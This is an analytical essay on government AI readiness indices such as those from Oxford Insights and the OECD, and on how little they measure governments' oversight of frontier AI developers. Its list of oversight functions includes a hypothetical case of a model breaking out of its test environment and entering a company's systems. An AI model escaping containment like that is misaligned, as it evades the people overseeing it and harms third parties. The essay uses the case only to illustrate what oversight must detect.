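# Government AI readiness indices and what they leave out about oversight

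## What a readiness index is, and what overseeing frontier AI requires

A government AI readiness index is a published score of how well placed countries are to adopt, promote and govern artificial intelligence (AI). Most also rank the countries. The best known comes from Oxford Insights, a British consultancy. Its 2025 edition, by Iida, Rahim and colleagues (2026), scores 195 countries on 69 indicators. Each indicator is a single measured fact, such as whether a country has published an AI strategy. The index groups indicators into dimensions and dimensions into pillars, then combines the pillars into the overall score.

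Iida and colleagues report that national governments, UNESCO and the G20 use the index as a benchmark, so readers can easily take a high rank as evidence of a much narrower ability, that of examining frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day) and acting on the findings. Whether it is such evidence depends on how the score is calculated and what examining those models requires.

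### From a concept to a score

A readiness index is a composite index, a single number made by putting several indicators on a common scale, weighting them and combining them. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre wrote the standard manual, the *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008). Six tasks produce the number, and some of the handbook's ten steps check the finished result.

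The makers of an index first choose a concept and then pick indicators for it. The OECD's handbook advises them to start from what is desirable to measure rather than from whatever data exist. When data run short, they use proxies, which are indicators that stand in for something hard to measure directly. For example, the handbook describes using the number of employees with access to a computer as a proxy for the number who use one.

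The next step is to handle missing data. When a country has no value for an indicator, the index's makers can drop the country or estimate the value, for example by using the average of the other countries. Estimates are safest when the gaps are random, but often they are not. In the handbook's example, high-income households are less likely to report their income. No statistical test can show whether the missing values depend on the values themselves. Missing data can have a large effect on a ranking. Miller and Stirling (2019) placed China 20th in *Government Artificial Intelligence Readiness Index 2019*, an earlier Oxford Insights edition, and attributed that position largely to missing data points.

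The fourth task is normalisation, because nobody can add research papers to megabits per second. The usual method is min-max:

$$I_{qc} = \frac{x_{qc} - \min_c(x_{qc})}{\max_c(x_{qc}) - \min_c(x_{qc})}$$

Here $x_{qc}$ is the raw value of indicator $q$ for country $c$, and the minimum and maximum are over all countries in the index. The worst country gets 0 and the best gets 1, or 100 on the 0–100 scale that the European Commission's *10 step pocket guide to composite indicators and scoreboards* describes. If lower values are better, the index makers reverse the indicator first.

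Weighting and aggregation finish the job, most simply through a weighted arithmetic mean:

$$CI_c = \sum_{q=1}^{Q} w_q I_{qc}, \qquad \sum_{q=1}^{Q} w_q = 1$$

The weight $w_q$ is the share of the total that indicator $q$ contributes. According to the OECD, most composite indices use equal weights, but this is still a choice of weights and can disguise the lack of any basis for choosing others. When every indicator has the same weight, a dimension with six indicators also counts twice as much as a dimension with three.

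Suppose an invented index with three indicators and several dozen countries, two of which are A and B.

| Indicator | Lowest and highest value in the index | Country A: raw value | Country A: scaled | Country B: raw value | Country B: scaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI research papers per million people | 0 and 400 | 320 | 80 | 100 | 25 |
| Quality of online public services | 0.2 and 1.0 | 0.84 | 80 | 0.60 | 50 |
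| Public staff able to test frontier models | 0 and 200 | 0 | 0 | 150 | 75 |

With equal weights, A scores 53.3 and B scores 50.0, so A ranks higher although it employs nobody who could test a frontier model. This is called compensation, where a high score on one indicator offsets a low score on another. Other methods put B ahead using the same data. If the makers give the third indicator half the total weight and split the rest evenly, A falls to 40.0 and B rises to 56.3. If they keep equal weights but multiply the scaled values and take the cube root (the geometric mean, which the OECD recommends to makers who want less compensation), A gets 0 and B gets about 45.

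B's score also depends on what other countries report. If one of them reports 2,000 testers, the maximum rises from 200 to 2,000, and B's score for its 150 testers falls from 75 points to 7.5. Under equal weights, B's total falls from 50.0 to 27.5, again with nothing changed in B. Min-max scaling is known to be sensitive to extreme values like this.

### Rankings, databases and annual reports

People often cite three kinds of publication as though they were one. A ranking, like the one from Oxford Insights, scores countries and puts them in order. A policy database or dashboard collects strategies, laws and data series for users to search. The OECD's AI Policy Observatory is a prominent example, and *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool* (Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues, 2024) noted that it had no index or ranking at the time. An annual report with country comparisons, such as Stanford University's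 AI Index Report, offers charts and commentary on many topics and leaves readers to put them together.

The name "AI index" doesn't show whether a publication gives countries an overall score. Puerta Pereira's *The State Of The Art of Existing AI Indexes* surveys nine "AI indexes", and two of them, including the Stanford report, have no overall score. Stanford's AI Index team publishes its ranking separately, in the Global AI Vibrancy Tool, which Fattorini and colleagues describe and which covers 36 countries. A the claim that "the Stanford AI Index ranks the country third" almost certainly refers to the tool.

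Each kind of source supports a different claim. A rank gives a country's position relative to others, and it can change because other countries changed or because the index's makers revised their method. A database entry is evidence that a document or body exists. A country chart in an annual report gives one quantity, such as private investment, which readers can at least argue about directly.

The Stanford report and the Oxford Insights ranking both date from the end of 2017. Yoav Shoham, a Stanford computer scientist, conceived the AI Index, and his team launched it on 30 November with seed money from AI100, a long-term study of AI at the university, according to Stanford News' *Stanford-led artificial intelligence index tracks emerging field* (2017). Stanford HAI's *The 2017 AI Index Report* (2017) covered AI as a field of research and business. It measured activity in the field and technical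 performance, and included an exploratory "vibrancy" measure that combined trends in academia and industry. Shoham called it very US-centric and named government investment as something still to add.

Oxford Insights' first ranking of governments' AI readiness put the United Kingdom first, and IoT Tech News (2017) had reported it by 12 December 2017. Miller and Stirling recall that the ranking was meant to assess how well placed national governments were to benefit from AI in their own operations and public services. Coverage grew from OECD members in the first edition to 194 countries and territories in the 2019 edition.

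Shoham (2017) made the case for the project in a magazine article, *Towards the AI Index*, published on 28 December, four weeks after the launch. The goal was to give public conversation about AI a factual basis. AI100 was about three years old when the index appeared, so the dates rule out Puerta Pereira's account, in which the article prompted the creation of AI100 and AI100 then produced the report.

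### What oversight consists of

Here, oversight means a government's examination of AI developers and their systems, with the power to act on what it finds. It has six functions. The examples are hypothetical and show what a government would need to be able to do day to day.

- Obtaining information: a regulator orders a developer to hand over the results of its internal safety tests, and can fine the company for holding some back.
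- Gaining access to models: government evaluators get to use a new model several weeks before release, including a version without the filters that make it refuse dangerous requests.
- Testing them: the evaluators have the staff, computers and test environments to measure how far the model gets when it attacks a simulated company network.
- Detecting incidents: an agency learns within days that a model has broken out of its test environment, from a mandatory report or, failing that, from a whistleblower or the company whose systems it entered.
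- Acting on findings: the agency can delay a release until the developer has fixed a fault, and the order holds up in court.
- Staying independent of developers: the testing body draws its budget from the treasury, and it can publish an unwelcome result without the developer's consent.

Governments often assign the testing to an AI safety institute, a public body that tests advanced models or researches their risks (the United Kingdom's is now called a security institute). A country can have an institute and still lack effective oversight. The institute might have excellent testers but see only what developers choose to show it, or it might have early access to models but no power to stop their development or release.

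The functions depend on one another, so oversight is hard to capture in an average. Access is of little use to a government without testers. If no authority can act on the results, even good tests leave the decision with the developer. Strong powers to demand documents can partly make up for poor access to the model itself. But an arithmetic mean would place a government with five functions in good order and no power to act five-sixths of the way to oversight, which is too high.

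### Two meanings of governance

A tax authority that uses an algorithm to select returns for audit has to make sure that the algorithm is accurate, lawful and open to appeal. As the system's buyer and operator, the state can write conditions into the contract, publish a register of its systems, train its officials, and switch the system off. Overseeing a company that trains a frontier model is a different task, because the company owns the system and knows far more about it than any official does. The government's leverage comes from law or from the company's goodwill. A government can be very good at managing the AI it uses and have hardly begun to oversee frontier developers.

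Readiness indices tend to put a government's rules for its own use of AI and its rules for companies under the same heading, "governance". In the edition by Iida and colleagues, the governance pillar concerns the principles by which a government shapes how AI "can be developed and adopted". The government promotes those principles through its own public sector practices, wider implementation, and an adaptable environment for compliance. A strong score could therefore come from careful rules for civil servants, rules for companies, or a mixture. The overlap is partly historical, because the index was about AI in public services until the 2025 edition and so naturally looked at the state's own conduct. The new question, "To what extent can a government harness AI to benefit the public?", is broader and includes the mitigation of AI's harms. A separate pillar, Resilience, includes monitoring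 new risks to national safety and security. Some of this is close to oversight, though how close depends on the indicators.

In a note to the same edition, the chief executive of Oxford Insights distinguishes "model makers", the handful of nations with the resources to build cutting-edge AI, from "model takers", which manage its effects. An index of 195 countries has to use indicators on which most of them can score above zero. The power to halt a frontier model's release is relevant to very few countries, so almost all of them would score zero on an indicator for it. That is a decent reason to leave it out of a global index, but it means the total score doesn't show whether a country has that power.

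### Rules on paper and results in practice

Researchers who measure the quality of government faced a version of this problem long before AI indices existed. In *Governance Indicators*, Kaufmann and Kraay (2008) distinguish rules-based indicators, which record whether a law or body exists on paper, from outcome-based indicators, which record what happens in practice. For corruption, a rules-based indicator might record whether a country has an anticorruption agency, and an outcome-based one might record whether political interference undermines the agency's work. Kaufmann and Kraay place the two types at opposite ends of a continuum and treat every indicator along it as an imperfect proxy for something nobody can observe directly.

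Rules-based indicators are attractive because they are clear and easy to check, but Kaufmann and Kraay identify three drawbacks. First, coding a rule takes more judgement than it appears to. In 2007, Kenya had both a constitutional right to information and an official secrets act that could cancel it. Second, a rule's effect on the outcomes people care about is often unknown and may take years to appear. Third, practice can depart from the rule entirely. In all 41 countries of the 2006 Global Integrity Index, it was illegal to accept a bribe, and all but three had an anticorruption commission or something similar. These countries included the United States, which ranked 23rd of 207 on a separate measure of control of corruption, and the Democratic Republic of Congo, which ranked 200th.

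In their comparison on elections, an indicator of electoral rules had a slightly negative correlation with a household survey that asked whether elections were free and fair. Expert ratings of how the same institutions worked in practice had a correlation of 0.46 with the survey, which is much better but still far from perfect.

Most of those 41 countries were developing economies, so the result may apply less to the main homes of frontier developers, which are richer than most of the sample. In a study of the ease of starting a business, Kaufmann and Kraay found that written rules matched firms' experience quite closely in industrial countries but only weakly in developing ones. But unlike business registration, which is old and routine, testing frontier models is new and needs rare skills, and even a competent state can pass an AI law well before it has hired anyone who could apply it.

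Outcome-based indicators are also flawed, because they are hard to trace to a particular policy and often use arbitrary scales, such as a rating from one to five. In AI oversight, a rules-based indicator might record that a country has an AI safety institute. An outcome-based one might record that the institute tested four frontier models before release last year and that developers changed two of them as a result, which would take far more work to verify in 195 countries. Kaufmann and Kraay also warn of "reform illusion", where a government changes a rule only to show progress on an indicator. The temptation to do this is strongest when the indicator is a yes-or-no item.

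### Two questions about validity

Validity is the degree to which a score measures what people take it to measure, so readers bear some responsibility for how they interpret it. An index can be reasonable for its makers' purpose but poor for someone else's, and Oxford Insights does not offer its index as a measure of frontier AI oversight.

To check whether the indicators cover the concept, one lists what the concept requires (here the six functions) and looks for an indicator of each. Omitting a function is a more serious fault than weighting it badly, since no choice of weights can correct the omission. The OECD warns that composite indices may lead to inappropriate policies if they ignore aspects of performance that are difficult to measure.

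The OECD tells index makers to correlate a finished index with other measures, but agreement supports the index only to the extent that those measures are independent. Kaufmann and Kraay point out that two sets of experts may agree because both are right, or because one copied the other's mistakes. AI indices can also share inputs. Miller and Stirling used a United Nations index of e-government, and the International Monetary Fund's AI Preparedness Index, according to Puerta Pereira, also uses United Nations data on online public services. If the two indices agree, part of that agreement comes from their shared source. Better evidence on oversight would be a record of government actions, such as publishing an evaluation of a named model or delaying a release.

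An index could pass the second test while failing the first. Miller and Stirling describe the top of the 2019 ranking as countries with strong economies, good governance and innovative private sectors, and such countries may well also be the ones that can afford to test frontier models. The scores would then correlate with oversight without measuring it, and national income might predict oversight just as well. A harder comparison would include only rich countries, where income no longer explains the ranking, but so few of their governments have any record of frontier oversight that one or two cases could decide the correlation.

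## How the Oxford Insights Government AI Readiness Index is built

The 2025 edition was the latest listed on Oxford Insights' website at the end of October 2026, although the company had invited governments in August to submit evidence for the index. Iida and colleagues count the 2025 edition as the eighth. In a press release of 6 October 2026, *Cities Integrating AI Into Public Services With No Common Framework*, Oxford Insights proposed a similar index for cities, also with six pillars.

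Almost everything that determines a country's score changed between the 2024 and 2025 editions: the question, the indicators, the pillars and the weights.

### The three-pillar index, up to 2024

Until 2024, the index assessed how ready governments were to implement AI in public services. The 2024 edition covered 188 countries, as The Tashkent Times reported, and used 40 indicators across ten dimensions and three pillars: Government, Technology Sector, and Data and Infrastructure. These pillars suit an assessment of implementation. For example, a health ministry that wants software to read X-rays needs officials who can run the project, companies that can supply the software, and the data and networks it requires.

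UCLA's *Data Critique*, a university page about the dataset, describes a score made entirely of plain averages. The makers averaged the indicators in each dimension, then the dimensions in each pillar, then the three pillars:

$$CI_c = \frac{1}{3}\sum_{p=1}^{3}\frac{1}{D_p}\sum_{d=1}^{D_p}\frac{1}{n_d}\sum_{q=1}^{n_d} I_{qc}$$

Here $D_p$ is the number of dimensions in pillar $p$, and $n_d$ is the number of indicators in dimension $d$. The weights are equal within each group, but the 40 indicators don't count equally toward the total. An indicator in a dimension with five indicators counts for less than one in a dimension with three.

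The index measured regulation mainly through Governance and Ethics, one of four dimensions in the Government pillar (the others were Vision, Digital Capacity and Adaptability). The dimension's five indicators were data protection law, cybersecurity, regulatory quality, ethical principles and accountability. Under the index's formula, the dimension made up one-twelfth (8.3%) of the total score, and each indicator made up one-sixtieth (1.7%).

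Only the item on ethical principles was specifically about AI. That item and the one on data protection law were rules-based, because they recorded whether a text existed. Regulatory quality and accountability are closer to outcome-based measures, but they rate how a state behaves in general. A country with sound institutions, secure networks and a privacy law could therefore earn most of the marks for Governance and Ethics without having decided anything about AI companies. Those things do matter to a hospital that buys an AI system, which needs a privacy law and a secure network but has little use for a power to inspect the developer's next model.

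Puerta Pereira's survey dates from September 2025, so it concerns this older design. It put the index under "AI development & adoption" rather than "AI governance & responsibility", which seems right because Governance and Ethics made up one-twelfth of the score.

### Why the question changed

Iida and colleagues give three reasons for the new question, which asks how far a government can harness AI to benefit the public. First, improving public services is only one way to do this. A government can also buy AI systems, build its own, or promote their use in schools, hospitals and the wider economy. Second, the benefits are not certain. As AI becomes more capable and people use it for more consequential purposes, the harms grow in scale and severity, and a government has to limit them while it manages the change to an economy that uses AI. Third, governments look to the index for general advice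 on how to respond to AI, and a question about public services alone was too narrow for that.

Limiting harm is only one of several purposes. In the makers' theory of change (their account of how government action leads to public benefit), a government starts with policy capacity and uses it to safeguard the public interest through governance measures and to secure the infrastructure that AI needs. With both in place, it can support the use of AI in the public sector and the development and spread of AI in the economy. Resilience then allows society to absorb these changes and still benefit. The makers assume throughout that a country will adopt AI widely, and they include no step in which a government examines a model and concludes that nobody should release it.

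Oxford Insights describes the framework as normative because it sets out what a government should think about, but it doesn't prescribe one route. Some governments will write a law on AI, while others will pursue similar aims through soft law (guidelines, codes and voluntary programmes), so Oxford Insights chose measures broad enough to credit either approach. This is a fair way to compare countries with different legal traditions. It also makes the index less useful for finding out whether a regulator can compel a company to do anything, because a binding order and a voluntary code can earn credit for the same goal.

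### The six pillars

The definitions below condense those of Iida and colleagues. The last column lists the parts that each definition names.

| Pillar | What a high score should show | Parts |
|---|---|---|
| Policy Capacity | The government can design and carry out AI policies that follow a clear national vision, and it commits resources to them and cooperates internationally | Policy vision; policy commitment |
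| AI Infrastructure | The government and others can rely on computing power, technical infrastructure and good data over the long term | Compute capacity; enabling infrastructure; data |
| Governance | The government promotes clear principles for developing and adopting AI that protect people's rights and society's interests | Governance principles; regulatory compliance |
| Public Sector Adoption | The government tries AI on public sector problems and expands what works | Digital policy; e-government delivery |
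| Development and Diffusion | The country has a mature AI sector and enough skilled people to spread AI through industry, research and civil society | Human capital; sector maturity; technology diffusion |
| Resilience | The government manages the social, economic and environmental effects of widespread AI use, and prepares for new risks to safety and national security | Societal transition; safety and security |

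The parts are probably the index's dimensions, because there are fourteen of each and Iida and colleagues use several of the same names when they discuss regional results.

The AI Infrastructure pillar and the Development and Diffusion pillar describe a country's economy more than its government. A data centre counts towards a country's computing power no matter who owns it. The United States leads both pillars, with 91.77 for infrastructure and 88.16 for development, and China is second in both, with 78.36 and 74.67. Both countries therefore gain points for hosting large AI companies, whether or not their governments supervise those companies.

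The definition of Public Sector Adoption relies partly on a proxy, treating a government's ability to deliver services online as proof that it expands successful AI projects. Estonia comes top with 99.63, which is plausible for a state that moved its services online early, but good online services don't necessarily use AI. The score also partly reflects what researchers can see from abroad. China gets only 49.02, less than Zambia's 53.49. Iida and colleagues think that China's overall rank of eighth understates its capabilities, because its government discloses little about its initiatives and outsiders have limited access to data on deployment.

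### What the researchers count

The report by Iida and colleagues doesn't list the 69 indicators or name the source of each. Readers who want the exact coding of an item need the dataset, which the company offers for download. But the report does contain all six pillar scores for all 195 countries, and readers can infer a good deal about the underlying data from them. Scores bunch together when a pillar consists of yes-or-no items, because it can take only certain values, and spread out when it uses measured quantities such as network speeds or research output.

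Policy Capacity has the clearest pattern. Of the 195 scores, 192 are whole or half points, and they cluster at intervals of roughly four points: 4, then 7.5 and 8, then 11.5 and 12, and so on up to 100. Eighteen countries score 0, and four (Australia, Egypt, Serbia and the United Kingdom) score 100. Scores spaced like this come from a checklist. The three exceptions are Sweden (89.04), Taiwan (79.15) and Micronesia (19.92), whose decimals may come from estimates for missing items.

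The checklist seems to cover mostly documents. The Tashkent Times named five lower-middle-income countries that had formalised their AI visions in 2024: Ghana, Nigeria, Sri Lanka, Uzbekistan and Zambia. All five score between 53.5 and 80.5 for Policy Capacity in the 2025 edition, while the Bahamas, Panama and Venezuela, whose strategies were still in preparation, score 8, 23 and 15.5. Iida and colleagues attribute Nigeria's 80.5, the 35th-highest score, to increased investment in its AI sector, detailed policy documents and a "stated intention" to collaborate more internationally. Unlike investment, an intention is not something a government has done, so it is about as rules-based as an indicator can be.

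Oxford Insights was interested in AI strategies before it added the new pillar. Its *Government AI Readiness Index 2023* (2023) treated the release and announcement of strategies in lower-income countries as a hint that governments that had been slow to formalise their plans were gaining momentum.

The Governance pillar appears to combine checklist items with finer measures. Six countries (Bahrain, Mauritius, Peru, Slovakia, Slovenia and the United Arab Emirates) score exactly 72.50, and another four score exactly 61.25. A six-way tie is very unlikely unless the scores come from the same few yes-or-no or graded items. Other scores have irregular decimals, such as the United Kingdom's 92.27 and Ireland's 94.57, the highest in the pillar, so for at least some countries the pillar includes something finer than a checklist. Almost all Resilience scores are irregular, which suggests that this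 pillar relies more on measured quantities or on ratings taken from other indices.

The report's regional chapters show more directly what the researchers looked for. The table below lists facts from those chapters under the Governance and Resilience pillars. The placement of each fact is inferred from the pillars' definitions.

| Fact that the researchers recorded | Example | Likely pillar | Type |
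|---|---|---|---|
| Published AI ethics principles | In Sub-Saharan Africa, 14 countries are preparing principles and only Namibia has published guidelines | Governance | Rules-based |
| A law on AI | Peru and El Salvador have one | Governance | Rules-based |
| A sandbox, in which companies try out products under a regulator's eye | Brazil selected three companies for its sandbox in October 2025 | Governance | Rules-based if the item records only that a sandbox exists, outcome-based if it records what companies did there |
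| A commitment to monitor AI risks in the national strategy | 13 countries in Sub-Saharan Africa | Resilience | Rules-based |
| A detailed method for assessing those risks | 4 countries in Sub-Saharan Africa | Resilience | Rules-based |
| Membership of the international network of AI safety institutes | Kenya is the only member in Sub-Saharan Africa | Resilience | Rules-based |

Some of these facts suggest scoring on a scale. The researchers distinguish published ethics principles from principles in preparation, so a natural scale would have three levels: no principles, principles in preparation (for partial credit), and published principles. Commitments to monitor risk and methods for assessing it could form a similar scale. Thirteen African governments have committed to monitoring risks, and four have written down methods for assessing them. The chapter on the region doesn't say how many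 have carried out an assessment, which would be an outcome-based indicator.

No single document determines a country's Governance score. Namibia has the only published ethics guidelines in its region but scores 52.88, far behind Rwanda (78.75) and Nigeria (78.13). El Salvador has an AI law but scores 49.75, below Chile's 53.54. Either such documents carry little weight or these countries do badly on many other items. Both are likely, since the pillar also covers a government's own public sector practices.

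The index appears to give countries credit for the amount of AI law they have on paper. Iida and colleagues attribute the EU's part in Western Europe's strength in Policy Capacity, Governance and Resilience to its extensive AI legislation, which they note is still gradually coming into force. No regulator can have enforced a provision that doesn't yet apply, so any credit a country gets for such a provision in 2025 is for having the rule, not for enforcing it.

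### Membership of the safety institutes' network

The index item closest to frontier oversight is membership of the network now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. According to the UK AI Security Institute, the network dates from November 2024 and has ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. The members work on shared methods for measuring and evaluating advanced AI, and in 2025 they met in San Diego for workshops and exchanges with researchers and industry.

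A yes-or-no item on membership would record that a government takes part in technical discussions about testing, whether or not it has tested anything, so Kenya and the United Kingdom would get the same mark.

Because the European Union is a member, the researchers have to decide whether its member states get credit too. Nine countries are members in their own right. If only those nine get credit, the other 186 of the 195 countries get none, and the item does little except separate a small group from everyone else. If EU membership also counts, 35 countries get credit. France gets credit either way, but Germany gets it only if EU membership counts.

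The Resilience scores don't show how the researchers chose. Denmark has the highest score in the world, 90.01, though it belongs to the network only through the EU. Kenya ranks 18th in the world with 70.74, about 13 points ahead of the next country in its region, Côte d'Ivoire, with 57.53. Membership may have helped Kenya, but it probably doesn't explain the whole lead. An average pillar in this index has 11 or 12 indicators, and if Resilience has that many with equal weights, one indicator can add no more than about nine points to the pillar score.

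The Resilience pillar's definition also includes the social, economic and environmental challenges of widespread AI adoption, so plans to retrain workers or limit data centres' energy use would fit it, as would plans for dealing with a dangerous model. Jamaica, which is preparing a strategy to make its workforce ready for AI, ranks 52nd on Resilience but 99th overall.

### Reconstructing a score

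The plain mean of the six pillar scores doesn't give the published total. For the United States the mean is 87.68 and the published total is 88.36. For the United Kingdom the difference is larger, 80.91 against 77.75. The pillars must therefore have unequal weights. Iida and colleagues don't state them in the report, but anyone can work them out from the scores. If the total is a weighted arithmetic mean of the pillar scores, each country with a known total supplies one equation, in which the six weights are the unknowns. The report's regional chapters give totals for eight countries (the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Canada, Brazil, Chile, Peru and Uruguay), which is more than enough for six unknowns. The solution is a set of round numbers:

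| Pillar | Inferred weight | United States: score | United States: points | United Kingdom: score | United Kingdom: points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy Capacity | 10% | 92.50 | 9.25 | 100.00 | 10.00 |
| AI Infrastructure | 25% | 91.77 | 22.94 | 72.49 | 18.12 |
| Governance | 15% | 82.50 | 12.38 | 92.27 | 13.84 |
| Public Sector Adoption | 15% | 92.87 | 13.93 | 68.93 | 10.34 |
| Development and Diffusion | 25% | 88.16 | 22.04 | 68.46 | 17.12 |
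| Resilience | 10% | 78.28 | 7.83 | 83.30 | 8.33 |
| Total | 100% | | 88.37 | | 77.75 |

The American total comes out 0.01 above the published figure, which is no more than expected when the inputs are rounded to two decimals.

The inferred weights also fit data that was not used to find them. The Astana Times' *South and Central Asia Steps Up AI Readiness* (2026) gives totals of 66.55 for India, 58.91 for Türkiye and 56.70 for Kazakhstan, and applying the weights to those countries' pillar scores gives the same totals to two decimals. Report.az's *Azerbaijan climbs 41 positions in Government AI Readiness Index* (2026) lists Azerbaijan's six pillar scores and its total of 48.96 from the December 2025 version of the index, which Oxford Insights later replaced because it contained incorrect scores. The weights reproduce that total too, so the company evidently corrected the data and kept the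 formula.

The inferred pillar weights can't be far off. Moving one percentage point of weight from AI Infrastructure to Governance would raise the United Kingdom's calculated total by 0.20, about twenty times the largest error for any of these countries. Another change in the weights might cancel that difference for the United Kingdom, but it would be very unlikely to do so for the other eleven countries too. The pillar weights don't show how much each dimension or indicator counts within its pillar, and the index may no longer use the plain averages it used in 2024.

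Half of the total comes from AI Infrastructure and Development and Diffusion, the two pillars that mostly describe a country's technology and economy. Governance and Resilience, where any measure of oversight would have to appear, together make up a quarter. Both also cover many other subjects, so the share that concerns frontier models must be smaller. If Resilience divides equally between societal transition and safety and security, the safety half is worth 5% of the total. If each pillar has the average number of indicators, a single indicator would be worth a little under one point out of 100 in Resilience and a little over two in AI Infrastructure.

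The index now gives more weight to what governments do than it did in 2024. The old Government pillar made up a third of the score. Policy Capacity, Governance, Public Sector Adoption and Resilience now make up half, though the old and new pillars don't correspond exactly. Governance alone has a weight of 15%, nearly double the 8.3% that Governance and Ethics had.

The table also shows why the plain mean is so inaccurate for the United Kingdom. Its best pillar, Policy Capacity, where it scores a perfect 100, has one of the smallest weights, and two of its three weakest pillars have the largest. The United Kingdom scores higher than the United States on Policy Capacity, Governance and Resilience, but these leads add up to only 2.7 points after weighting. The United States leads by 13.3 weighted points on the other three pillars, which leaves the published gap of 10.6.

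The good fit also confirms that Oxford Insights adds the pillar scores rather than multiplying them, so a high score on one pillar can offset a low score on another. Bolivia scores 0 for Policy Capacity, but its total under the inferred weights is still about 27.5, which ranks it 139th.

The 2025 index has a new question, new indicators and new weights, so its ranks aren't directly comparable with those from 2024. Iida and colleagues still report movements between the two editions, such as Spain's rise from 31st to 13th and China's from 23rd to eighth. They attribute China's rise to growing evidence of its capabilities, and Spain did set up a national AI safety regulator in 2025. Measuring how much of either rise was real would require scoring both years by the same method.

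## What the OECD's AI indicators measure

Oxford Insights has to judge most governments from the outside, but the OECD can ask its member governments questions directly, and it uses their answers in some of its work on AI. The OECD's AI work includes three instruments that are easy to confuse, partly because two of them share a website, the OECD.AI Policy Observatory.

| Instrument | Subject | Source of the data | Coverage | Result |
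|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD.AI Policy Navigator (the policy database) | Individual laws, strategies, bodies and programmes | National officials and OECD analysts | More than 80 jurisdictions and organisations | Searchable entries without scores |
| OECD.AI Index | How far countries follow the OECD's recommendations to governments on AI | 28 AI-specific indicators | OECD members | A composite index with five components |
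| AI component of the Digital Government Index | How well prepared central governments are to use AI themselves | A survey of government officials | 36 OECD members and 8 candidates for membership | A score for "AI maturity" |

The observatory had no index when Fattorini and colleagues described it in 2024. The OECD added one in February 2026, so a phrase like "according to OECD.AI" can now refer to either a database entry or a score.

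### The policy database

The OECD has collected national AI policies since 2019, at first through an online survey. Each country can appoint national contact points, the officials who submit its policies and correct old entries. The OECD's 2023 guidance for these officials sets out three questions: which bodies coordinate AI policy across government, which initiatives carry out the OECD's recommendations to governments, and which initiatives deal with ethical challenges such as fairness, safety and accountability.

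For each initiative, the official lists the relevant OECD principles and policy areas, gives budget information, and states whether the initiative received private funding and whether anyone has evaluated it. The evaluation is of the policy, so a "yes" doesn't mean that anyone has tested an AI model. The official also chooses at least one of 25 policy instruments, such as a national strategy or an AI regulation, and picks the closest one if none fits.

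The OECD has since replaced this database with the Policy Navigator, which holds over 1,300 initiatives. OECD analysts now submit entries alongside the contact points, according to the database's entry about itself, the OECD's *Global AI Initiatives Navigator (GAIIN)* (2025). A contact point added that entry in July 2025, and it counts as one initiative, as a law would. A typical entry shows who added it and when, the initiative's category and type, whether the initiative is still active, and the year it began. The database also has a field for whether an initiative is binding, which helps separate laws from voluntary codes.

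The OECD database's entry on the UK AI Security Institute, *AI Security Institute (formerly AI Safety Institute, AISI)* (2026), describes a body that evaluates frontier models before and after release, including models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, and develops tools for other evaluators. The institute dates from November 2023, but an analyst added the current entry on 17 July 2026. The database lists the institute under the category "National – AI governance bodies or mechanisms" and the type "Advisory bodies, offices or processes".

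That type is reasonable for an institute that reports its findings and leaves others to act on them, but it is very broad. It would also fit Czechia's Committee for AI, which the OECD's *Digital Government Outlook 2026* (2026) describes as a permanent advisory and coordinating body. The committee publishes action plans for the national AI strategy and sets performance indicators for them, while the British institute tests models for dangerous abilities. Only the free text in the entry shows this difference, and even that doesn't list which models the institute has tested, on what terms developers gave it access, or whether any developer changed a model as a result. The institute's published test results are much better evidence of what it can do than the entry is.

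A count of entries also leaves out the free text. Suppose one country passes a law that lets a regulator inspect frontier developers, while another publishes a strategy, appoints a committee to follow it, opens a research fund and writes ethical guidelines. The second country would have four initiatives to the first's one. Its count could be even higher, because the 2023 guidance included instructions for classifying a strategy that a country was only "planning to launch", and it allowed data protection laws and quantum computing programmes that mention AI.

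Counts also depend on how diligently people fill in the database. The total was just over 800 in February 2023, from 69 contributors including the European Union. Some of the growth to 1,300 must be new policy, but the OECD says the Navigator draws on more sources than its predecessor, so a country's count could have risen while its policies stayed the same. The budget and evaluation questions reveal little about effects, because a budget measures what a government puts in, and the fact that someone evaluated a policy doesn't show whether it worked.

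A researcher studying oversight could still use the database to filter for governance bodies and binding rules, list candidates, and then check each one's powers and record elsewhere. Some entries, including the British one, concern the supervision of AI developers, but the database has no field for how well any government supervises them.

### The OECD.AI Index

The OECD (2026) published the index's technical paper, *The OECD.AI Index*, on 19 February 2026. The index measures how far countries have implemented the OECD Recommendation on Artificial Intelligence, which contains ten principles. Governments adopted them in 2019 and updated them in May 2024. Five of the principles describe how the organisations and people who build and operate AI should behave, and they include principles on safety and accountability. The other five are recommendations to governments. The index has one component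 for each of the recommendations, which the OECD lists as follows:

1. Investment in AI research and development
2. An inclusive ecosystem in which AI can develop
3. Governance and policy that support AI and fit together across borders
4. Skills, and preparation for changes in the labour market
5. Cooperation between countries on trustworthy AI

The OECD describes the index as anchored in all ten principles, but the principles for developers have no component of their own. A country's score therefore does not obviously reflect whether the AI companies on its territory build safe systems, or whether anyone checks that they do.

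Each component has sub-components, and each sub-component has one or more indicators. There are 28 indicators in all (OECD, 2026), an average of between five and six per component. Some come from data the observatory already had, and the OECD developed others for the index. The OECD turns the indicators into scores by following the usual steps in its own handbook, from estimating missing values to weighting.

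#### The governance component

A measure of oversight would most naturally belong in the third component. The recommendation behind it asks governments to promote a policy environment that helps trustworthy AI move from research into use. It asks them to consider controlled settings for testing and scaling up AI systems, to prefer rules that set a goal and leave some freedom in how to reach it, and to cooperate so that different countries' rules are compatible. It also asks them to review their regulations and their mechanisms for assessing AI systems.

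A regulatory sandbox would fit the part about controlled settings. Companies generally apply to join one because it helps them bring a product to market lawfully. But to test whether a frontier model can break into a company network, a government evaluator needs access that the developer might prefer to refuse.

Interoperable rules mainly benefit companies that sell in several countries. They could also help oversight if governments agreed to recognise one another's tests or share incident reports. But two countries can have fully compatible rules even if neither has any power over frontier developers.

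The part of the recommendation about assessment mechanisms comes closest to oversight. A government could improve these mechanisms by giving its safety institute a legal right to test models before release, or by writing better guidance for hospitals on choosing diagnostic software. Neither has priority in the recommendation.

A country could follow the OECD's entire recommendation and still be unable to order a frontier developer to do anything. So even if the OECD measured implementation perfectly, it would not be measuring frontier oversight. A supervisory body might earn a country some credit on this component, but a high score wouldn't be evidence that the country has one.

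#### Inputs from the survey of governments

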